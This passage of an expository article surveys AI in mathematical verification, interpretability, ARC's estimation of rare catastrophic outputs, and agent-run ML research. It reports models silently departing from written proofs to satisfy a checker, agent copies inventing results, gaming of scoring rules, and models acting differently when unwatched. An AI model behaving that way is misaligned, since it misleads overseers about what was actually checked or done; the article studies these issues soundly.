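In a small first experiment, they gave ChatGPT a wrong proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked for a Lean version of the argument. The proof factors the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which can't be right, because at x = 0 the product is −1 and the polynomial is 1. ChatGPT returned a valid Lean proof based on the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). A reader who saw only that the Lean file compiled might conclude that the original proof was sound.

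Something similar happened in the Navier–Stokes code, although there nobody has shown that the paper is wrong. Lemma 8.6 uses an operator N that differentiates functions in the direction (√2 − 1, 1). The lemma bounds the result of undoing N on a function F that is doubly periodic on the plane and has average zero. The proof breaks F into waves with whole-number frequencies k = (k₁, k₂). Up to a constant, undoing N divides each wave by (√2 − 1)k₁ + k₂. This number is never zero, because √2 is irrational and F has no wave with k = (0, 0), but it can be small. For k = (12, −5) it is about −0.03, which makes the wave 34 times larger. In general, the wave grows by at most a constant times 1 + |k|.

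If F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, the size of its wave at frequency k shrinks at least as fast as |k|^−(m+4). Undoing N can add one power of |k| and taking m derivatives can add m more, which leaves |k|^−3. The number of frequencies of size about n grows like n, so the sum over all waves behaves like the sum of 1/n², which is finite. The paper therefore bounds m derivatives of the result by m + 4 derivatives of F. The Lean code sums a series with exponent 4 instead of 3, so it needs m + 5 derivatives and proves a weaker lemma.

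This mismatch is probably harmless, since anyone can confirm the paper's version by hand and the weaker lemma was enough for the Lean proof of the main theorem. But Lean's kernel never checked the lemma as printed, so a mathematician who used it in another proof would be relying on the unchecked version.

The other mismatch that Bastounis and colleagues examined is in a proof that two solutions with the same starting data must be the same. The paper bounds one quantity in terms of the difference between the two solutions. The Lean bound also involves the gradient of that difference, which makes the two bounds hard to compare. The paper cites a known theorem about an operation called the Riesz transform, in a setting where that theorem is hard to prove. The Lean proof uses a setting where the same fact is easy to prove, but this requires an extra derivative, which is why the gradient appears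 in its bound. GPT-6 Astra may have done this to avoid formalizing the cited theorem.

Bastounis and colleagues trace such mismatches to the way people ask for formal proofs. The AI system gets a correct formal statement and a written proof, then revises its Lean code until the kernel accepts some proof of the statement. Nothing in this process rewards following the written argument, and if that argument has an error, the system can finish only by departing from it. Gemini did much the same when it silently repaired the broken sorting routine.

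A mathematical text can be ambiguous in ways that depend on whether some object in it is well defined. Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving every such ambiguity is harder than the halting problem, which no program can solve in every case. This is a worst-case result about all possible texts, so it doesn't show that faithful translation is rare. Mathematicians manage it every day, though slowly.

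Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that OpenAI's paper contains an error, and they accept that the Lean code establishes the main theorem. OpenAI replied, according to the Hindustan Times, that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. This is probably right, and it concedes the point. Lean has not certified the argument in the paper, which is what anyone who wants to learn how a fluid can break down will read. At a meeting in London in late October, Kevin Buzzard, a Lean specialist at Imperial College London, complained that the AI labs are doing only one part of the job.

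### Using AI to find the errors

For the manuscripts without Lean proofs, an obvious option is to have AI systems read the mathematics as a referee would. Nie, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, present OSVerify, a tool for this. One agent breaks a proof into pieces and proposes errors, and another judges each proposed error separately as imaginary, minor or substantial. Nie and colleagues poll the second agent 16 times per error and reject the proof if the verdicts are bad enough. This division of labor makes sense because confirming an error is easier than finding one. VALG also uses separate reviewers, but OSVerify has a narrower aim. It is meant to remove as many wrong proofs as possible while almost never rejecting a correct one, so that experts have fewer papers to read.

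Nie and colleagues tested it on proofs that people had already judged. They deliberately used fairly weak models to imitate cases where the mathematics is too hard for the checker. The table shows the percentage of wrong proofs that each method caught with gpt-oss-120b while rejecting at most 5 percent of the correct ones.

| Method | Putnam competition problems | Hard2Verify (competition problems) | First Proof (research lemmas) |
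|---|---|---|---|
| One overall verdict | 0 | 54.4 | 0 |
| Sixteen overall verdicts combined | 38.4 | 69.2 | 35.9 |
| OSVerify | 70.4 | 84.7 | 58.0 |
| OSVerify with a specially trained validator | 89.6 | 83.2 | 62.3 |

On research lemmas, OSVerify still accepted about four in ten wrong proofs. The test set had only 59 wrong and 35 correct proofs of these lemmas, so the 5 percent limit on rejecting correct proofs allowed the tool to reject just one. Nie and colleagues also chose the rejection threshold on the same proofs they used for scoring, so the figures are somewhat optimistic.

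They then ran OSVerify with stronger models on eleven OpenAI preprints, each of which claims to solve a central problem in its field. It found a nontrivial mistake in every one. Human experts confirmed the mistakes, and the main conclusions held after the papers were revised. These claims come from the tool's makers, including Liu, so his account of the test is not independent. The result is still striking, and it fits what Das and colleagues found in their own models' proofs, where the theorem was correct but the written argument had flaws. It also suggests that 17 corrections in 722 papers is a poor guide to the number of errors.

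Liu gives another example, from a paper he co-wrote on the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for over 50 years. Twelve rounds of review by Claude and Codex found nothing wrong with an early draft. OSVerify then found an error that affected three places, although it was running an older OpenAI model. Reviewers with similar training can all miss the same error, so twelve clean reviews are weaker evidence than they sound. Bowkis and colleagues described the same danger for ten papers that share one unexamined assumption.

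### How much work is left for people

If a specialist needs two weeks to check a paper, checking all 722 would take about 28 years of work. That estimate depends heavily on its assumptions. It would fall to about 14 years if checking one paper in each family were enough, or if people skipped the half that arrived with some verification, though Lean does not check the printed arguments in those papers. If many of the manuscripts are like the Navier–Stokes paper, two weeks is far too short.

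A hundred specialists could get through 28 years of work in about 15 weeks, which is a lot but not impossible. But for many of these problems, only a handful of people could judge a proof quickly, and they would have to drop their own research. Checking a solution takes two working weeks, or about 80 hours, while producing one takes three hours' worth of computing. The imbalance also grows with the next release, since OpenAI could run the same model on another 4,000 problems.

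Automated review could change this, since Liu estimates that OSVerify takes one to five hours to check a paper. At five hours each, 722 papers would need about 3,600 hours of running time, and many copies can run at once. People would then only need to confirm the errors it reports and decide how far to trust the papers in which it finds none.

### Proofs that nobody understands

Some mathematicians think understanding proofs is a bigger problem than checking them. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that 25 Fields Medal winners signed an open letter in September arguing that solving problems is only a means to "conceptual understanding and insight". On this view, a large stock of correct proofs does little for mathematics if nobody has absorbed them.

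Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, is enthusiastic about AI tools, which gives his criticisms of them more weight. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), he looked forward to solving thousands of problems at once and studying them statistically. But The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero* reports his argument that AI-assisted proofs often lack an account of how someone got to the result, along with the side benefits of getting there. He would rather build separate machine-friendly infrastructure, such as libraries of rough proofs that people later refine, than train models to write ordinary journal papers. After the Navier–Stokes announcement, he warned in a comment quoted by Willison (2026) that if a rumor is enough to bring a massive AI effort down on a problem, researchers may stop sharing promising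 directions.

Li and colleagues compared machine proofs with human ones, using all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements*. They had Claude Opus 4.6 (three times), Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra prove each proposition, then compared the citations in each proof with those in Thomas Heath's English edition. They measured overlap as the number of citations two proofs share divided by the number of distinct citations across both. If Heath cites four results and the model six, with three in common, the overlap is 3/7, or 0.43. The average was about 0.37 between AI and human proofs and 0.68 between AI runs. About 40 percent of the AI citations went to definitions, common notions and postulates, compared with 13 percent of the human ones. Models tended to rebuild arguments from these foundations where Euclid would use an earlier theorem.

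This fits the complaint that machine proofs are hard to learn from, since a reader learns more from seeing which earlier theorem a proof relies on. But part of the gap exists because Euclid often uses definitions without citing them. His textbook is also a narrow sample of how people prove things.

Others expect the tools to catch up. Zvi concedes that nobody can yet show that AI is better than people at final verification, but he thinks this will take only a little longer. He argues that the models' checking must already be good, because many mathematicians would love to find a mistake in OpenAI's papers and would otherwise have found many more. His argument is weakened by its timing, soon after the release, when few people could have read much, and by OSVerify later finding mistakes in all eleven preprints it checked. The speed of formalization is better evidence for his view. Baker (2026),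 in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, recalls that he was preparing a post about AI's impact on mathematical research when he heard about the Lean formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, and that he was preparing one again the next week when the Navier–Stokes news broke. Bastounis and colleagues also provide some evidence for Zvi's view. When they asked ChatGPT whether the Lean code matched Lemma 8.6, it found the extra derivative in three and a half minutes. They had told it where to look and what they suspected, but someone could ask the same question about every lemma in a paper.

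I find it likely that machines will soon do most of the line-by-line checking.

Whether people will understand the results is a separate question, and it matters more for some uses than for others. A company that wants a guarantee about a particular system can use a proof nobody understands, as long as people can read the theorem's statement, but a theorist deciding what to try next needs the idea behind the proof.

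### The check that needs experiments

The first two checks also apply to deep learning theory. The kernel works the same way whatever the subject, but matching the statement to the paper will often take longer, because theorems about learning tend to have long lists of assumptions. The Riemann hypothesis can be stated in a line or two, while VALG's tensor theorem needed four technical conditions.

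Pure mathematics has no real counterpart to checking whether the assumptions hold. The closest equivalent in the Navier–Stokes case is asking whether the equations describe water. OpenAI acknowledges that a real fluid can't move infinitely fast, so a breakdown marks where the equations stop being a good model. This doesn't bother mathematicians, because their question was about the equations, but alignment researchers need to know about the real systems that their theories model.

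A textbook theorem about gradient descent shows what can go wrong. Suppose the curvature of the loss surface is never more than β. Then one step with learning rate η gives

L(w − η∇L(w)) ≤ L(w) − η(1 − βη/2)‖∇L(w)‖².

If β is less than 2/η, the subtracted term is positive, so the loss falls at every step until the gradient is zero. The proof takes a few lines, Lean could check it easily, and the formal statement would match the textbook. But plain gradient descent on real networks typically pushes the sharpest curvature up to about 2/η. With η = 0.01, the theorem applies only if the curvature is below 200, and training tends to bring it to about 200. So the guarantee fails under the conditions in which networks actually train. Theorists learned this by measuring the curvature during training.

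Theorists could test VALG's tensor theorem in the same way. They could run alternating least squares from many random starts, record how far the space of possible fits turns in total, and see how often that total stays below the limit the theorem assumes. If it almost never does, they could drop the theorem without reading its proof, but if it often does, they would have a reason to try to prove the assumption.

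Experiments are better at refuting assumptions than at confirming them. The honesty theorem for debate assumes that training converges, and a run that fails to converge is a clear counterexample. But a hundred converging runs on small models don't show that a much larger model will converge. The assumption that users' questions resemble the training questions is even harder to confirm, because the dangerous cases are the ones nobody thought to include. Theorists would also have to repeat the measurements for each new kind of network, though they would never need to recheck the Lean proof.

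## Automated interpretability and how to test an explanation of a network

Theorists who want to test their assumptions on real networks need to know what happens inside those networks, and finding out is slow. A researcher picks one small part of a network, guesses what it does and tests the guess. Automated interpretability gives this work to AI systems, which could examine millions of parts while a person examines a few, so theorists would have far more observations to explain. But theorists can build on a description only if they can tell whether it is right, and a fluent description can be badly wrong.

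### Scoring a sentence about a neuron

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2, a much smaller language model. A neuron here is a single gate that produces a number, its activation, for each token the model reads.

First, GPT-4 reads some passages together with the neuron's activations and writes a short explanation, such as "names of Canadian cities". It then uses the explanation to guess the activation on each token of a passage, without seeing the real activations. Finally, a program calculates the correlation between the guesses and the real activations, which is 1 if they rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 if they are unrelated.

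Suppose the explanation is "names of Canadian cities" and the test sentence is "She moved from Toronto to Montreal".

| | She | moved | from | Toronto | to | Montreal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation (a) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Guess (g) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The correlation is

Σ(a − ā)(g − ḡ) / √(Σ(a − ā)² · Σ(g − ḡ)²),

where ā and ḡ are the averages, 3 and 3.33. The sums give 120/√(110 × 133.3), or about 0.99, which is nearly perfect.

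But suppose the neuron really responds to any capitalised word after the start of a sentence. On "my friend Margaret lives in toronto", the real activation is 10 on "Margaret" and 0 elsewhere, while the guess is 10 on "toronto" and 0 elsewhere. The correlation falls to −0.2. The first sentence did not reveal that the explanation was wrong, because its only capitalised words after the start were Canadian cities. In the same way, the original levels did not reveal the coin-collecting agent's error.

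GPT-4 produced explanations that scored at least 0.8 for just over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300. The vast majority of its explanations scored poorly, and people wrote better ones. OpenAI reported that most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting and that the method worked less well on larger models. Scores rose when a stronger model wrote the explanations, and when GPT-4 had to think of possible counterexamples and revise its explanations. These gains support the hope that interpretability will speed up as AI improves.

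OpenAI's researchers also acknowledged that even a high-scoring explanation may only describe a correlation and fail on unfamiliar text. Their method covers only what makes a neuron fire, not how the rest of the network uses its output. A neuron that fires on full stops might cause later layers to capitalise the next word, or it might help to count sentences. The explanation "full stops" would score equally well in both cases.

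*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) proposed two stricter tests. One checks whether the neuron fires on all the texts that refer to the concept and on no others, which would have caught both "Margaret" and "toronto". The other changes the neuron's activation and checks whether the model's handling of the concept changes too. In these tests, even GPT-4's most confident explanations had high error rates and little or no causal effect.

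OpenAI hoped that models would eventually form, test and revise hypotheses as an interpretability researcher does. Research agents make this possible, but an agent that searches for high scores will find explanations that score well whether or not they are true, so the value of its work depends on how well the test separates true explanations from false ones.

### An explanation as a numerical estimate

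The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to replace verbal explanations of networks with numerical estimates. ARC's *AlgZoo* defines an explanation of a trained network as an estimate of its loss deduced from the weights. The usual way to estimate the loss is sampling, or running the network on random inputs and averaging the results. ARC wants a method that does at least as well as sampling with the same amount of computing.

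Let M be a network whose inputs x come from a known distribution, and suppose we want to estimate its average output E[M(x)]. If the output has variance V, averaging N random runs gives a typical squared error of V/N. ARC's "matching sampling principle" is the conjecture that, for every kind of network, some method achieves this error in about the time N runs take, without assuming that unseen inputs behave like the ones it has tried. The method may use an explanation of the network's structure that is at most a constant factor longer than the list of weights.

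A very small network shows how this can work. Its inputs, x₁ and x₂, are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. The first layer computes h₁ = ReLU(x₁) and h₂ = ReLU(x₂), and the output is ReLU(h₁ − h₂).

Each h has a mean of 1/√(2π), about 0.399, and a variance of 1/2 − 1/(2π), about 0.341. The difference h₁ − h₂ therefore has a mean of 0, a variance of 0.682 and a standard deviation of 0.826. The estimate treats this difference as if it also followed a bell curve. The average of ReLU over a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation s is s/√(2π), so the estimate is 0.826 × 0.399, or about 0.329.

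The exact answer is 1/(2√π), about 0.282, so the estimate is 0.047 too high. Sampling would need about 120 runs to get an error of that size, whereas the estimate took only a few lines of arithmetic.

The error comes from treating the difference as if it followed a bell curve. The difference is exactly zero a quarter of the time, which would never happen with a bell curve. In a wide network each gate adds up hundreds of small contributions, and such sums are usually close to a bell curve, so the approximation improves as the network gets wider.

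The Alignment Research Center (ARC) does not expect people to understand these explanations. According to ARC's *Competing with sampling*, an explanation could be as large and incomprehensible as the network, as long as an algorithm can use it to calculate the estimate. Simon and colleagues have a different aim, since they think people overseeing AI systems will need a theory they can read.

### What ARC has solved

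Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, solved the problem for wide networks with random weights, as networks have before training. (An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a network of plain layers like those in the ReLU depth question.) Their method carries a summary of the activations from layer to layer, made up of cumulants, which are the means, variances and covariances, plus higher-order numbers that measure how far the distribution departs from a bell curve.

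They proved that for a fixed number of layers, a width of n and a small enough target error ε, the method takes time proportional to n/ε², compared with n²/ε² for sampling. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, while the experiments mostly used ReLU. At a width of 256, the best versions needed about 1,000 times less arithmetic than sampling with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times less with four. With eight hidden layers, the version that tracked cumulants up to the fourth order did worse than sampling. In actual running time, the method is often slower than sampling because ARC has not seriously tried to optimize the code.

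Theoretical error analysis showed that the obvious version of the algorithm would fail when the same neuron appears more than once in a cumulant, and it suggested two corrections. When Wu and colleagues removed the corrections, the error stopped shrinking as the network got wider.

The method did best on rare events. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a test of whether a number exceeds 3, and estimated how often it does. With about as much arithmetic as 5,695 sample runs, the method estimated the probability of events about as rare as one in 570,000 to within 30 percent. A set of 5,695 samples would have about a 1 percent chance of including even one such event.

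### Why rare events matter for alignment

ARC wants to use these estimates on a classifier that labels a model's outputs as catastrophic or harmless. Developers would estimate the probability of a catastrophic output, then train the model to reduce it. This plan doesn't require anyone to define a network's "goal". If a model has a bad goal that would lead to a catastrophe under some rare condition, the estimate should include that risk even if testers never produce the condition.

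Sampling is weak here because a million tests without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below about three in a million. As with the honesty theorem, the guarantee weakens further if users' inputs differ from the tests. An estimate based on the network's structure could in principle establish much lower failure rates. In ARC's example, the classifier reports a catastrophe only when three separate conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the three probabilities separately would take about three million samples, compared with about 10¹⁸ to check the combined probability directly.

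The calculation assumes that the three conditions are independent. If they have a common cause, such as a model that recognises when nobody is watching, the true probability could be as high as 10⁻⁶, a trillion times the calculated value. Deceptive behaviour would tend to make separate failures happen together. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes the task as breaking a frightening object into pieces that cannot conspire, and notes that examining neurons one by one would miss deception, because deception depends on how neurons interact.

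A network with random weights has no goals to hide, so the solved case gives no evidence about the danger of hidden goals. Wu and colleagues used the method to train a small network to match the outputs of a larger random one. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary gradient descent, possibly because the method's accuracy guarantees no longer hold once training starts to change the weights.

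In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, researchers at the Alignment Research Center compare their plan to a proof by induction. Random networks are the base case, and the inductive step would be a method for updating the explanation every time gradient descent updates the weights. They expect this step to be much harder, because training can make a few particular higher-order cumulants important, and an estimator that tracks only the low-order ones would miss them.

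### Ten weights, thirty-two weights and 432 weights

ARC's AlgZoo is a collection of small trained networks, with 8 to 1,408 weights, on which people can try to produce such estimates. ARC has focused most on the networks that read a sequence of numbers one at a time and pick the position of the second-largest.

The smallest of these has ten weights and reads two numbers, so it only has to pick the smaller one. It makes a mistake about once in 13,000 tries, a figure ARC's researchers derived from the weights. They showed that the network calculates a₀x₀ − a₁x₁ and chooses a position according to the sign. The coefficients a₀ and a₁ depend on which of six regions the pair (x₀, x₁) falls in. In four regions, the difference between the coefficients always favours the right answer. In the other two, the coefficients would have to be equal for a perfect score, and they match to within about one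 part in 2,048.

Mistakes therefore happen only when the two inputs are almost equal. On a plane with axes x₀ and x₁, these pairs fill two thin wedges beside the line x₀ = x₁, with a combined angle of about 1/2,048 of a radian. Because the inputs come from bell curves, every direction in the plane is equally likely, and the error rate is

(1/2,048) / 2π ≈ 1/13,000.

This is very close to the rate that ARC measured. Getting it by sampling would take tens of thousands of runs.

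ARC also has a stricter standard, which counts how many coincidences an explanation relies on. A check that could equally have gone either way counts as one bit. For the ten-weight network, the researchers checked ten signs, compared four weights with 1, and compared the coefficients in four regions, for 18 bits. The two near-equalities hold to one part in 2,048, which would happen by luck about once in 2¹¹ tries, so they add 11 bits each. The total is 40 bits, which ARC considers a plausible measure of how strongly training selected these weights. An explanation that needed far more bits than training supplied would leave coincidences unexplained, even if everything in it was true.

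The next network has 32 weights, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5 percent of the time. ARC's researchers used approximate symmetries to avoid checking every region and roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. They think they more or less understand the network.

ARC's researchers know a lot about the network with 432 weights, which reads ten numbers and is right 95.3 percent of the time, but they do not understand it. One of its 16 neurons holds approximately the largest number so far, leaving out the latest. Others hold similar maxima that leave out a different position. The researchers also built a network by hand on this principle, with 22 neurons and an accuracy of 99 percent. But 11 of the trained network's neurons are mostly too densely connected to interpret this way, and the approximation errors grow as the analysis reaches more complicated neurons. None of this gives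 an estimate of the trained network's accuracy.

The same gap appeared when ARC put the network online and readers analysed it. In *Okay, you successfully nerd-sniped me into interpreting the model*, a reader reported that the activations of four neurons closely fit a simple formula based on the largest number so far, the second-largest and the time since the largest appeared. Another reader found that the network is always right when all inputs except the two largest are set to zero. That reader also found that the network's internal state follows a spiral, and that its position on the spiral indicates the answer.

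These explanations are excellent by the standards of the GPT-2 experiment. Someone then asked in a reply whether the argument could be turned into an estimate of the network's accuracy, with correlations deduced from the weights instead of observed in runs. The reader responded with a formula for the final state, given which gates are on at each step, but wasn't sure it met the request.

ARC has made this an open challenge, which is to find a method that estimates the accuracy of the 432-weight network as well as sampling does with the same amount of computation. To keep a method from succeeding by luck, its error is averaged over many copies of the network with noise added to the weights. ARC would consider a solution a major breakthrough, though a frontier model has billions of times as many weights.

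### Proving that a network performs well

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross and colleagues tested explanations by using them in proofs. They trained small transformers (the architecture behind language models) with a single attention layer to find the largest of K numbers, then proved lower bounds on the models' accuracy.

One can always prove such a bound by running the network on every input and counting the correct answers. If an input is four whole numbers from 0 to 63, that takes 64⁴ runs, about 17 million. With ten numbers it takes about 10¹⁸. A shorter proof has to cover many inputs at once, which requires some knowledge of how the network works, for example that its attention goes mainly to the largest number. Gross and colleagues found preliminary evidence that understanding does shorten proofs. They also found they could use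 the tightness of a bound to judge how faithful an explanation is. If a network is right 99.9 percent of the time, an explanation that lets us prove at least 95 percent accuracy captures more of what the network does than an equally short one that lets us prove only 40 percent.

This test is much harder to fool than the one for GPT-2's neurons. A false explanation of a neuron can score 0.99 on that test, but one used in a valid proof can only lead to a weak guarantee or to none. A proof assistant could also check the proof.

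Proofs are difficult because a real network never matches its explanation exactly. Suppose that, under the explanation, the right answer beats its nearest rival by 5 points, but the network also contains 100 small leftover terms, each of which could shift the gap by up to 0.1. A proof must allow for all 100 pushing the wrong way, a total of 10 points, so it can't guarantee the right answer. If the leftovers are unrelated to one another, they will usually add up to about 1 point, and the network will be right. Gross and colleagues call these leftovers "structureless errors" and consider the way they compound a key obstacle. They suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of the typical case. These estimates are close to what ARC does, but they lack the certainty that makes proofs attractive.

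Gross and colleagues' work was also limited to one-layer networks on a toy task. They could not shorten one part of the proof much, and they learned nothing qualitatively new about the networks.

### Whether these problems suit an AI mathematician

Both approaches reduce the specification gap. A lower bound on accuracy is a precise statement about a given list of weights. The 432-weight challenge has a numerical target that a program can score, so an AI system could try thousands of methods overnight. ARC's researcher describes the search for estimators for new kinds of random network as "extremely parallelizable" and suitable for outside academics. An AI mathematician could do this work too and check its results by proof and experiment.

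ARC's lack of a formal definition of "mechanistic" is a weakness. Its informal rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Suppose a network takes 20-bit inputs, a simple analysis of its weights suggests an average output of 0, and 100 trial inputs all give 1. Sampling would put the average at 1. ARC's kind of estimator should answer 100/2²⁰, about 0.0001, because it counts the 100 observed outputs and has no structural reason to expect the same from the rest. This answer makes sense if the network might behave differently when nobody is testing it, even though it looks perverse.

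Without a definition, nobody can state the rule in Lean. An AI system rewarded for beating sampling could therefore hide some sampling inside a complicated method, and a person would have to find it. ARC's first attempt at the principle allowed a trivial solution, in which the explanation contained the answer and the estimator copied it out. ARC's researchers repaired this by requiring the estimator to answer randomly chosen questions about the network. AI systems could help find loopholes like this one, but ARC's researchers still rely on intuition to decide what counts as a loophole.

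A larger gap is that ARC has no general way to write down the structure in trained networks. Its researchers believe that some such structure must explain any departure from what their estimators predict. The researcher who wrote the 2026 overview says that ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type, and calls continued failure on simple examples "a huge red flag". An earlier attempt, on two-layer networks with only the second layer trained, had made substantial progress by late 2025 but was incomplete.

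The finished weights may also not be enough to explain a network. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights could be scrambled like that, analysing them would be hopeless. ARC therefore plans to watch the whole training run and record each piece of structure as gradient descent adds it. This would bring its problem close to the central question of deep learning theory, which is what gradient descent builds and when.

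The problems AI could work on now are mostly about random or tiny networks, and the problem that bears on inner alignment still has to be formulated. This is less pessimistic than the position of Kumar's critics, who saw almost no well-defined problems whose solution would help. These problems at least lead towards a useful one, and a solution for trained networks would matter a great deal. A reliable estimate of the chance of catastrophe would help developers even if they never learned the network's goal, though the method would still need a good catastrophe classifier and a realistic distribution of inputs. The 2026 overview says that ARC has spent very little time on the distribution, and gives as a personal opinion that the most neglected part of the plan is the question of which behaviour to reward.

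ARC's plan depends on two bets, which its executive director assesses in *Returning to ARC*. The first is that every regularity in a computation has an explanation, which the director thinks very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the regularity, so that a search like gradient descent could find both. The director thinks this is less likely than not. Overall, the director gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. If the approach fails, there is a good chance that ARC will know within 6 to 12 months. Its researchers already use AI extensively, and ARC is hiring someone to automate more of the work. These odds are one insider's guesses, but the director is asking others to join the project and so has little reason to understate them.

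### From single networks to a theory

Even a perfect description of one network is not a theory of deep learning. A complete account of the coin-collecting agent would show that it follows the rule "move right", but not whether a second agent would learn the same rule if it started with different weights or if its training included a few levels with the coin elsewhere.

ARC's method would be more general than a collection of descriptions, since one estimator would have to work for every network of a given kind. But it would assess a network during or after training, so engineers still could not predict which goal a training run would produce, which is the kind of forecast UK AISI wants. Assessing networks this way may still be enough for safety. If engineers can reliably detect a bad network, they can discard it or correct it and train again, just as a factory can reject faulty parts without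 a theory of why they fail.

A theory that predicts how new networks behave needs observations comparable across networks. Theorists discovered that the sharpest curvature hovers near 2/η because they could measure the same number in every network. A hundred thousand English descriptions of neurons provide no such common measure, because one network's "Canadian cities" neuron may correspond to a combination of six neurons in another network, or to nothing.

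Sun and Toneva (2026) address this problem in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*. They give an algorithm for estimating whether two networks share the same interpretation, which they tried on transformers. They also prove conditions for equivalence based on how similar the networks' internal representations are. An automated system could use a tool like this to sort many networks by the algorithm each has learned, and theorists could then look for what determines which algorithm a network learns.

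Even the two-neuron version of the coin game would make a useful test. An AI system could train a thousand such agents, varying the starting weights and the share of levels in which the coin is somewhere else, and work out from the weights which rule each agent learned. Theorists would then predict which rule an agent trained with a new share would learn, before anyone looked at its weights.

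## AI agents that run machine-learning research

Much of deep learning theory, including the power laws and the 2/η curvature, rests on experiments. Training a thousand coin-collecting agents and recording which rule each one learned would be another experiment. Lean cannot check whether a program trained the right networks or whether the researcher picked a sensible dataset. To speed up theory, an AI system would therefore have to run good experiments, and people would need a way to tell that they were good. Two studies from the summer of 2026 tested AI agents on machine-learning research and got opposite results, although both mainly used the same model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

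### Two papers that their graders rejected

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) studied whether agents can answer an open research question. Most earlier tests gave agents a number to improve. Other teams had sent AI-written papers to conferences for anonymous review, but conference review is a noisy measure. When NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them. A developer can also submit many papers and report only those accepted.

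Kirgis and colleagues instead gave agents the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions. The answers were not online, so the agents could not look them up. An author of each submission then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would.

One question was whether researchers can break a language model's "persona", its stable patterns of behaviour, into separate traits and adjust each by changing the weights. The other concerned TabPFN, a network that takes a table of labelled examples and predicts the labels of new rows. Its accuracy can fall without warning when the new rows come from a different source, and the agent had to design an alarm for this that works without the correct labels. Both questions are close to deep learning theory because they concern how a trained network behaves in new situations.

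Each agent had six days, rented graphics processors (GPUs), full web access and $3,000 to spend on model use. It could start copies of itself for smaller tasks and get criticism from several AI reviewing tools.

The engineering went well. The agents surveyed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. When a missing system directory kept crashing four rented machines, the agent found and fixed the cause. Five times, a copy of the agent reported invented or misrepresented results, and the agent supervising it caught the problem each time. Before the runs, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a survey question expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. In practice, people had to patch one software bug, extend the deadline by a day and ask for more readable drafts.

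The graders rejected both papers. David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute gave the persona paper 2 out of 6. He found the agent's experiments "bizarre", its main traits apparently hand-picked, and its prose so hedged that it hid what the agent had done. Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto gave the TabPFN paper 1 out of 6. That paper made two main negative claims. The first was that no alarm can detect a change in how labels depend on the rows if the rows themselves look the same as before, which is true almost by definition because the alarm has access only to the rows. The second was that looking inside the network gives no advantage. The agent based this on the failure of a handful of signals it had designed itself, which Nguyen called "proof by example". The agent also proposed an alarm that uses only the network's predictions. It scored 0.76 on artificial shifts, where guessing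 scores 0.5, but only 0.60 on real ones.

Both agents' logs begin with reasonable hypotheses, similar to the authors' own early ideas. But each agent tested its most ambitious idea first, on small or artificial data, dropped it when the result was negative and moved on to something less interesting. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. In fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the same problems as the human graders, but the agents narrowed their claims and added caveats rather than starting over. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent and submitted papers over the page limit.

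Kirgis and colleagues worried that OpenClaw, the software they had used to run the agents, was holding the model back, so they repeated the TabPFN experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the company's own software for agents. This agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on testing hypotheses, and left nearly 100 hours unused. It found a real dataset in which the rows had shifted and honestly reported a negative finding, but Kirgis and colleagues concluded that its experiments were again too small and that it had contributed nothing new.

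Two questions are a small sample. The graders knew an AI system had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control. They could not test Anthropic's strongest model, because Anthropic had deliberately limited that model's abilities in this kind of research, and other strong models have come out since. Still, the faults the graders described are specific enough for other experts to check, and the AI reviewers had pointed out many of them too.

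### Ten faults with a score

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to fix ten known faults of language models, such as agreeing with a user's mistaken belief, lying under pressure and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours to train it out of a small open model.

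Each agent read a survey of the literature and a leaderboard of earlier attempts, then wrote up a method. After another AI system approved the code, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and a separate program scored the result. The agents could not train on the test questions or copy answers from a stronger model.

For each fault, the score combined three to five public tests, or benchmarks. On each one, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result the method had closed:

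c = (score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

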